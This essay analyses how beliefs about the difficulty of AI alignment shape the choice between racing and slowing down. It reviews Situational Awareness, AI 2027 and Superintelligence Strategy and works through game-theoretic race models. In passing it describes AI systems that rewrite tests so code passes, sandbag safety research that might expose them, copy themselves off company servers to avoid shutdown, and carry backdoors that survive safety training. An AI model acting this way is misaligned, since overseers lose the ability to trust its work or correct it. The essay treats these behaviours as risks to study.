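# How assumptions about the difficulty of AI alignment shape advice to race or slow down

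## The three works and the question that divides them

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend and stay within the limits they intend. Nobody knows how hard this becomes once AI systems are more capable than the people who build them, and the answer affects whether a country or company that leads in AI should go as fast as it can or hold back. People who think a competent team will solve alignment along the way have little reason to wait, while those who think it needs many years of research, and that a failure would be permanent, have a strong reason to wait.

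Three works from 2024 and 2025 take different positions on this question. All concern superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies must build it before China does. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another from trying to build it first. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how a race might end in catastrophe, with an alternative ending in which people keep control.

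### Basic concepts

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to make a faulty program pass its tests. An aligned assistant would fix the program, but a misaligned one might delete the tests or rewrite them so that any program passes. It need not be hostile to do this. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, so if honest answers and answers that only look honest score equally well, training rewards both.

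Adversarial misalignment is worse, because the system has goals its developers did not intend and knowingly works against its overseers to pursue them. For example, a model might help with safety research but deliberately do poor work on the one project that might expose it. *AI 2027* contains fictional models of both sorts, one that flatters its overseers without any plan and a later one that schemes.

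Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct powerful AI systems. A company might order a model's shutdown and find that the model has already copied itself onto servers the company does not own. Misalignment is a property of a system, and it need not lead to loss of control if the model is in a well-guarded datacentre. This is why some people worry less about misalignment than others who think it equally likely.

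A superintelligence would, for example, outperform both the leading number theorists and the leading military planners, but definitions vary slightly. *AI 2027* defines it as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter on *Superintelligence Strategy* defines it more loosely, as a system that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, so a predicted arrival date under one definition may not apply under the other.

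An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. A company uses its best model to design a better one, the better one does research faster, and the cycle repeats. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this effect with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much research progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario's September 2027, 300,000 copies of a model run at about 50 times human thinking speed and raise the multiplier to about 50, so the company makes a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. A shortage of computing power for experiments keeps the multiplier from rising further.

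The multiplier describes relative speed, so a high value may not last. In the scenario's example, human researchers halve the cost of training a certain class of model every year. A multiplier of 100 would shorten each halving to 3.65 days, but the cost might halve only five to ten times before diminishing returns and physical limits set in. Five to ten years of research would then take 18 to 37 days. Aschenbrenner similarly expects AI researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which implies an average multiplier of at least ten. This speed matters for alignment because a method of checking that worked on one model may fail on its successor a month later.

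### The authors and what they expected

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI regarded this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, which runs 165 pages in five chapters. He also launched an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across cognitive work, so he has a financial stake in the rapid progress he predicts. He wrote for outsiders, since he estimated that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming.

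Aschenbrenner got his dates by extending trends. The computing power used for training grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. Together these give a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four. Chatbots would also improve by becoming agents that can carry out tasks. He therefore expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. That made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" to him, with superintelligence by the end of the decade. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that it relied on a good deal of speculation. Aschenbrenner considered alignment unsolved but solvable, and his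 main advice was to protect the laboratories' secrets from the Chinese state and keep the democracies ahead.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was another former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material as a story. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios because they wanted a broad public argument. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview about the group's work, said that millions of people had read it, including US Vice President Vance.

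AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the race ending, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August, and superintelligence arrives in December. AI 2027 estimates how long each step would take human researchers alone, then shortens that time to account for AI's help. It says the pace through 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

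The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were somewhat later. When much of the probability is spread over many later years, 2027 can be the most likely single year and still be less likely than not. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Alexander's introduction, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

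*Superintelligence Strategy* came from people closer to government and industry. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper is about national security, and the Center recommends the longer expert version to policy professionals. The Center's account of the strategy gives no year for superintelligence. The argument starts from a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can then threaten its rivals, or loses control of it and endangers every state. Because rivals have cause for alarm in both cases, the paper recommends deterrence by the threat of sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It also recommends keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and investing in national competitiveness, such as domestic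 chip production.

Expected dates have since moved, most sharply in November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, still gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By 10 November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all its authors thought such a researcher would probably exist in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

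The biggest reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

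Other measurements suggest slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than such forecasts imply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The updated forecast relies heavily on one estimate, and the central data are withheld, so it could be reversed just as quickly.

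### Forecast, recommendation and a mixture of both

*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and describes itself near the top as "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, from what seemed most plausible to them. In it, OpenBrain's researchers notice signs that their newest model is working against them, the leadership overrules them, and only the successor model hides its aims successfully. Kokotajlo and colleagues then went back to the decision and asked what would most likely leave people in control from there. The slowdown ending is thus a conditional forecast, and it keeps every mistake the characters made before the branch. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending as a roadmap and reject many of the choices in both, although they do say that slowing down is a better choice than racing.

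The story form also affects how much readers should believe, because each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. Lifland accepted this on AXRP because he thought specific hypotheses were worth working through even when a particular one is improbable. A wrong guess about the month in which China steals a model does little to weaken the larger claim that AI research could speed itself up.

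The group made its recommendations later, in a separate work called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the team now called for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

*Superintelligence Strategy* was a recommendation from the start, so it should be judged by whether following it would make states safer. But it depends on a prediction that rivals would sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a project to build superintelligence. If they would not, the deterrent fails, however desirable it may be.

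Aschenbrenner both forecasts and advocates. He predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and calls this claim descriptive, meaning that it will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But in the preceding chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", he writes as an advocate. A reader could expect a government project and think it unwise, or want the United States to stay ahead while doubting that AGI is close. The forecast and the advocacy also reinforce each other, because officials who believe that a race has begun have a reason to join it, and this makes the forecast hard to judge from outside.

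### Racing in order to slow down

The three works do not line up on a single scale from "race" to "slow down." Aschenbrenner wants a comfortable American lead partly so that the United States can give up some of it if alignment runs into trouble during an intelligence explosion. On this view, only a country with a lead has the option of slowing down later, which is a reason to race now.

*AI 2027* shows why a thin lead makes it hard to pause. DeepCent is two months behind when OpenBrain's safety team asks for a pause, and OpenBrain's leadership fears that stopping alone would hand China control of the future. A two-month pause could seem too short to the safety team, because redesigning an AI system takes time. It could still seem ruinously long to the executives, because at a year of ordinary algorithmic progress per week, OpenBrain would forgo more than eight years of progress if that rate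 held.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also complicate the choice between racing and slowing down, because they recommend some of both. They want states to move quickly on chip factories and military uses of AI while deterring any state from a bid for dominance through superintelligence.

So how fast to develop AI depends on more than a view about misalignment. It depends first on alignment difficulty, meaning how much work, time and understanding it takes to align systems more capable than people. It also depends on the value of extra time, meaning how much a delay lowers the probability of losing control, since a hard problem is a reason to wait only if waiting helps solve it. Even useful time may go unused if no warning sign (evidence of misalignment before a catastrophe) appears, or if the evidence is too ambiguous to persuade the people in charge. Once persuaded, they must still be willing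 to spend the lead, which means giving up some of their calendar advantage or computing power to work on safety. How much they can give up depends on the rival. If the rival keeps going, each month of caution shortens the lead by a month, whereas a negotiated slowdown, an agreement to develop AI more slowly with some means of checking compliance, could give both sides time for that work.

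## How alignment difficulty enters the choice between racing and slowing

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose the leading country or company must choose once between racing and slowing down. It assigns a value of 1 to having its own superintelligence safely under its control, 0 to loss of control, and v to a superintelligence that a rival builds and controls. v is near 1 if the leader would barely mind the rival winning, and near 0 if it thinks that outcome is almost as bad as losing control.

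If the leader races, assume that it finishes first. It may still lose control of what it has built, with probability p_r, so racing is worth

1 − p_r

Slowing down changes the probability of losing control to p_s, but gives the rival a chance q of finishing first. The rival may lose control too, with probability r. Slowing is therefore worth

(1 − q)(1 − p_s) + q(1 − r)v

The first half of the sum covers futures in which the leader still finishes first and keeps control, and the second half covers futures in which the rival does.

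There are reasons to expect p_s to be lower than p_r. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), developers who race have less time for safety research at each level of AI capability. Competition also draws researchers, and AI systems that could do research, away from safety. Much safety research consists of estimating how dangerous models are, and these estimates are less useful to a developer that is racing.

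The formula doesn't account for the chance that a country that races still loses, or that a rival may speed up or relax when it sees the leader slow down. It also omits that leaders can change course halfway and can misjudge any of these probabilities. It assigns a value of 1 to the leader's own superintelligence even if the leader would use it badly, and adds no value for benefits that arrive sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others and the contest for first place. Of these, the formula clearly represents only the contest, through q and v.

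### Three cases

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. In all three cases, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first if the leader slows down (q = 0.3), and the leader values the rival's controlled superintelligence at 0.3.

| Alignment is | p_r | p_s | r | Value of racing | Value of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
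| Hard, but time helps | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In the easy case, slowing down reduces risk by two percentage points but gives the leader a 30 per cent chance of coming second, so racing is the better choice. Racing would still be better even if slowing down made the leader's own system perfectly safe, because slowing would then be worth only 0.79.

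When alignment is hard but time helps, slowing is worth about 0.60. This is the sum of 0.7 × 0.8, for futures where the leader still wins, and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, for futures where the rival wins. Slowing raises the leader's chance of keeping control of what it builds from 40 to 80 per cent, which outweighs the risk of losing the race.

In the nearly hopeless case, each chance of keeping control is one eighth of what it is in the hard case. Slowing is still about one and a half times as good as racing, but both are terrible. Anyone who would score a world without superintelligence above 0.07 should prefer not to build superintelligence, but this works only if the rival also refrains. If the leader stops and the rival builds alone, the leader can expect a score of 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, which is worse than racing. So a leader who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless has a strong reason to seek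 an agreement but little reason to stop alone.

The choice also depends on how much slowing down would reduce the risk. If the risk of racing is still 60 per cent but slowing down only lowers it to 55, slowing is worth 0.35 and racing 0.40, so the leader should race despite the high risk. Slowing is better only if it brings the risk below 48 per cent. Two people can therefore agree that a race would probably end in loss of control and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about what a delay would achieve.

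Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk that AI systems seize power under plans with different amounts of time and effort for safety work. He put it at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation gave developers about ten years for this work, and at 75 per cent if they made almost no effort. His intermediate plans include one in which the US government secures one to three years and another in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. These estimates are one researcher's judgements. The plans also differ in political will and in the amount of safety work, so delay alone would probably reduce the risk by less than the 68 percentage points between the highest and lowest estimates.

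### How the rival can reverse the result

Slowing down is better than racing whenever q is below

(p_r − p_s) / [(1 − p_s) − (1 − r)v]

Slowing down makes sense only if the leader's risk of being overtaken is below a limit, which is the safety it gains by slowing divided by what it loses if the rival finishes first instead. In the easy case the limit is 3 per cent, so slowing makes sense only for a leader who is almost certain to stay ahead. In the hard case it is 59 per cent.

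Suppose alignment is hard but the rival is so close that it would probably overtake a leader who slowed down. With q at 0.7, slowing is worth 0.32 and racing is better. If the leader considered the rival's superintelligence as good as its own (v = 1), slowing would be worth 0.52 and would again be the better choice. In the easy case, with q at its original 0.3, a leader who sets v above 0.95 should also slow down, because it loses almost nothing by coming second.

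A low v can make governments accept very large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the hard case, even officials who are not complacent about alignment would accept a 60 per cent risk of losing control if they saw no value in a rival's superintelligence (v = 0) and thought that slowing down would more likely than not make them lose the race.

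This makes v and q as important as any technical estimate, and they are easier to get wrong for political reasons. Officials who want to race can exaggerate how close the rival is, and people who want to slow down can understate how bad it would be to lose.

### The spectrum of difficulty

The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the difficulty of building safe advanced AI could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". It divided the spectrum into three kinds of scenario, which roughly match the three cases.

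In the optimistic scenarios, the techniques developers had in 2023 are largely enough to align AI. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles with less human feedback. The main dangers are then deliberate misuse, automation and shifts in international power.

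Catastrophe is a real possibility in the intermediate scenarios, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic distinguished easier intermediate scenarios, in which developers make steady progress by improving existing techniques, from harder ones, in which their best hope is to understand the computations inside a model.

In the pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said its role would then be to collect evidence that such systems can't be controlled and raise the alarm. If control were only nearly impossible, Anthropic might instead support halting AI progress while safety research continued.

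So the same company could have reason to press ahead, invest heavily in safety or call for a halt, depending on how hard alignment is, which it did not know. Anthropic's intermediate scenarios are by definition ones in which safety work helps, but waiting alone would not necessarily help. Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems may appear only in models of near-human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, a year's delay could be worth much more once such models exist than several years earlier. This supports slowing down near the dangerous threshold, although it also gives a safety-minded company a reason to keep building until it gets there.

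A leader who does not know which case it faces can average over them. If it thinks the three cases equally likely, racing is worth 0.47 and slowing 0.48. The nearly hopeless case hardly affects the comparison, because the leader will probably lose control there whatever it does. Most of the disagreement is about the other two, and a leader who thinks "easy" slightly more likely than "hard, but time helps" will race. An extreme pessimist and an optimist may therefore both see little value in a short unilateral delay, while someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable sees a lot.

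The average assumes that the leader learns nothing along the way. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that a US government project to build AGI keep measuring how hard alignment is and keep the option of stopping. She suggests tracking how well researchers can reduce deception and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task. It would be evidence that alignment is easier if their methods kept working as models grew, and harder if they repeatedly failed.

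This is sensible, but good results may be misleading. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that developers should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to go fast, which a leading developer can accept much more easily when no rival is close behind.

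### How competition makes racers less careful

In the formula, the risk of racing is fixed. But the risk depends partly on how many precautions the racers drop, and each racer has more reason to drop them if the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

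A weaker team can win by cutting safety. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1, so it loses to a rival with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3 but has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Cutting safety gains little when µ is large, because differences in capability usually decide the race. When µ is near zero, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

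Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The value 1 − e corresponds to v in the formula above. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it if its enmity is high. It also becomes slightly more likely to cause a disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by reducing safety. In equilibrium every team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that number is 1 or more.

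If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams and the enmity e between teams. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety far enough, but it would then run a higher risk of disaster. The leader only needs to cut its own safety to Δ/e to make overtaking not worth that risk. For example, with enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five. With a gap of 1, it could take every precaution and still win. In this model, a large lead lets the leader be cautious, as Aschenbrenner hopes it would for the United States.

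In the third version, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then afford to be careful and weak teams gamble. With µ = 1.5, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
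| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, which is why Armstrong and colleagues favour building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a specific reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the case. With two teams, knowing everyone's is slightly more dangerous at maximum enmity but slightly safer at an enmity of 0.5.

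Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues assume, optimistically, that a team taking full precautions faces no risk of disaster and knows from the start how to take them. Precautions slow the team down but don't require a discovery that may never come. Every disaster in the model therefore results from competition. The model fits a world in which alignment is manageable but slow. If alignment were nearly hopeless, a careful team with no rivals would still probably lose control, and reducing enmity between teams would help only if it led them to stop.

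### Racing at a loss

A racer who expects the race to turn out badly may still have a reason to continue. Tan (2026) calls this situation a "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states deciding when to deploy AGI.

Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and brings its owner a benefit V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

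first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same term for the catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares being first with being second. The comparison then depends only on whether πV is greater than I.

For example, let the AGI have an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, with V = 4, I = 1 and D = 20. The state that deploys first can expect to lose 1.8, and the other can expect to lose 4, so each state wants to go first even though it expects to lose by deploying. Each state prefers going first whenever V is above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 6.25. The suicide region lies between these two values. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a greater danger widens the region without giving either state a reason to wait. This can happen even when catastrophe is unlikely.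 In the example its probability is only 20 per cent, but the loss is large enough to make the expected value of deploying negative.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch its missiles may survive, so the more destructive it fears a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In the AGI race he describes, a state that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's system fails.

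The argument becomes even stronger if each state thinks it is more careful than the other, though at most one can be right. Suppose one state gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's a 70 per cent chance. Deploying first then seems to reduce everyone's risk by ten percentage points, which is worth 2 when D is 20. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It is larger than the whole investment cost in the example, so the state would deploy its AGI even if it had no other value. The premium also grows with D, so a greater fear of catastrophe can make a state race harder.

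The cancellation depends heavily on how Tan defines being second. He compares the payoffs when one of the two states deploys, and he assumes that a state that waits will be overtaken. This sets q to 1 in the formula at the start of this section. If both sides face the same risk of losing control, racing is worth 1 − p_r and waiting is worth (1 − p_r)v, so racing is better for any v below 1, however high the risk. Waiting was better in the hard case, where q was 0.3.

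Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and each side expects the other to accelerate. He notes that players in an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon could still choose to cooperate, so restraint could be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeded the advantage of being first. His own model omits the value of both sides waiting, which he leaves to future research. This is a serious gap because he also assumes that waiting makes AGI safer.

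Tan models the chance of solving alignment as π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which researchers learn, which is the same in both states. The chance starts at zero, rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and approaches certainty. Enough time would therefore always solve the problem, and the tragedy is that neither state takes that time. The equation does not allow for a problem that stays unsolved after decades of work.

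Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is to require each state to put down a large deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. He concedes that the ideal deposit, twice the cost of the catastrophe to one state, is more than anyone could pay. The second is to share the benefits. In the example, guaranteeing the second state about 44 per cent of them would remove the incentive to deploy too early, and an equal split would remove the advantage of being first. Sharing raises v, so it can help even if the states never agree on how dangerous AGI is. But it depends on the winner keeping its promise after becoming far more powerful than the loser.

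### When shared risk does lead to restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Tan's. In its model, two firms can each move at any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a continuing chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

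If this danger is low, the firms race. In an intermediate range, both racing and pacing (keeping development near the safety threshold) are equilibria, so what each firm expects of the other can decide the outcome. If the danger is high enough, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe does not deter states from racing, because they cannot prevent it by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a leader that pauses reduces its own risk. Coming second is also less harmful than in Tan's model, since the firm that is behind still earns profits and can catch up. High risk leads competitors to slow down only if slowing down makes them safer and they can survive losing the lead for a while. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence is closer to Tan's states,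 while a company that expects to lose some customers is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

The two models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually behave more safely when they know less about each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its competitor notices and responds. Teams in the older model choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other, so that model cannot capture this benefit of openness. The newer result probably applies better to companies that release AI models every few months.

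Fudenberg and Koh assume that alignment research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so firms cannot speed it up by spending money on it or by using better AI systems. In their model, a pause always works eventually because the threshold catches up.

How fast safety research advances affects whether the firms want to slow down. Suppose it advances at a fraction g of full speed. Keeping to that pace together is at least as profitable for the firms as racing forever if the yearly chance of disaster is at least (1 − g) times the rate at which profits would grow in an all-out race. If profits would grow by 4 per cent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, a 2 per cent yearly chance of disaster is enough. If safety research barely advances, keeping to its pace means almost stopping, and the chance of disaster must be close to 4 per cent. Slow progress on alignment thus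 increases both the need for caution and the profit the firms give up by being cautious.

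## Alignment as a solvable engineering problem in Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States can stay ahead in AI and still keep control of what it builds. His plan, in chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* of *Situational Awareness*, is for people to first align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, using several methods that each solve part of the problem. Those systems would then do the research needed to align much more capable ones. Because AI would do this work, he expects even a short delay to be very valuable.

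### Where human feedback stops working

Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Aschenbrenner credits this method with the success of ChatGPT, because earlier models were capable but usually answered with text resembling random web pages. Developers can also use it to train models to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to make a biological weapon.

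But people can only reward answers they can judge. Suppose an AI system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, and a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a hidden security flaw. Training then can't reward safe code or penalise unsafe code. Aschenbrenner saw early signs of this problem in 2024, when AI companies already had to pay expert software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code.

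The problem gets worse when developers train models by trial and error on long tasks. In Aschenbrenner's example, a company trains a model to run a business and make money. Lying, fraud and hacking can be profitable, so training may reinforce them unless somebody notices. He wants developers to be able to add basic constraints such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law", but nobody knows how to guarantee these in a superhuman system. He separates this from the political argument about which values an AI should have. Failures might range from an automated researcher falsifying one experiment to what he calls a robot rebellion.

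### Bets on the first superhuman systems

AI abilities are uneven, so by the time a model can do every part of an AI researcher's job, it will already be far better than people at some parts, such as writing code. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the systems that start an intelligence explosion to be somewhat superhuman. He compares their human supervisors to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a PhD, and the supervisors of a superintelligence to a first grader in the same position.

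He hopes to close the smaller gap with several research bets. The simplest relies on judging work being usually easier than producing it. A paper may take years to write, but an expert can judge its quality in a couple of hours, although catching fraud may take longer. Teams of experts could therefore spot much of the bad behaviour of a model somewhat smarter than they are. This has limits, since GPT-2 and even GPT-3 could not reliably have caught a malicious GPT-4.

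Scalable oversight uses AI to extend human judgement. A person who could never find one bug in a million lines of code can check a suspicious line if an AI critic points to it. In a related proposal called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. Aschenbrenner expects such methods to help when the AI's work is too long or intricate for people to check unaided. He is less hopeful when people can't understand the ideas involved, as someone who knows only Newtonian physics couldn't understand quantum physics.

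Aschenbrenner's favourite research bet is generalisation, though he admits he may be biased because he helped start this line of research. A model trained to be honest on easy questions that people can check may also be honest on hard ones they can't. Similarly, models trained on human ratings of English answers tend to behave well in French too. He and his colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea by having a small model, standing in for people, supervise a larger one. The larger model did better than the small one but recovered only part of its full ability.

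Interpretability research tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal computations. Aschenbrenner thinks fully reverse-engineering a large model is a long shot, perhaps as intractable as reverse-engineering the human brain. He is more hopeful about an "AI lie detector" that looks only for the internal signs of a lie. But he worries that most such techniques depend on someone knowing the true answers or on the techniques generalising well, so they may fail on systems far beyond human ability. He also wants developers to make use of models' reasoning in readable text, though he doubts that superintelligence would still reason this way.

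Finally, Aschenbrenner says developers should try to produce every failure in the laboratory before it happens outside. For example, they could plant a hidden bad behaviour in a model and see whether safety training removes it. Early experiments found that such behaviours can survive the training. Aschenbrenner says the science of measuring alignment is in its infancy. This is a serious weakness because the rest of his plan relies on measurements to decide when it is safe to continue.

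### Handing the research to AI

These bets are meant to align the first somewhat-superhuman systems, not superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner thinks people have no chance of aligning directly. By the end of an intelligence explosion, he expects 100 million automated researchers to have built systems whose architectures and training methods are very different from today's. His plan relies on automated alignment research to align those later systems. If people can align the first somewhat-superhuman systems well enough to trust them, they will have millions of researchers better than the best human ones to do this work.

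He attaches demanding conditions. Companies should be willing to devote a large fraction of their computing power to alignment research, and they should have extremely high confidence in their methods before each tenfold step in capability. Deciding to build the next generation should eventually be as serious as launching a military operation. He would also use security, monitoring and limits on the systems' abilities to make early failures survivable, although he expects true superintelligence to get around almost any such barrier.

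Aschenbrenner writes, "I am not a doomer." He argued strongly against an AI pause, and he thinks misalignment is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and authoritarian governments that might use superintelligence to rule for billions of years. Someone with these fears would think it very bad for a rival to get superintelligence, and so has a reason to race even if they also take misalignment seriously.

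Aschenbrenner's fears about alignment are mostly about speed. He thinks AI might go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. In that time, human feedback would go from working well to failing completely, leaving researchers little chance to find and fix what had gone wrong. The stakes would rise just as fast, and the first notable failures might already be catastrophic. Leaders would be making decisions on ambiguous data while a rival caught up. In a footnote, he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" that may be all anyone has.

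Aschenbrenner is optimistic about the technical problem but frightened of having to solve it in a hurry. These views are consistent, but they fit awkwardly with his opposition to a pause. He says alignment should be achievable if progress stays gradual and developers insist on rigorous tests, and an intelligence explosion threatens both conditions. He proposes taking extra time once the explosion is under way, when capable AI systems can make use of it.

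That answer depends on trusting the first automated researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Aschenbrenner asks whether such systems would be honest about their own safety research, and whether alignment research, whose results are harder to measure, can keep up with capability research. Both questions have become easier to study since 2024 because AI agents now do some alignment research.

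### What automated researchers can already do

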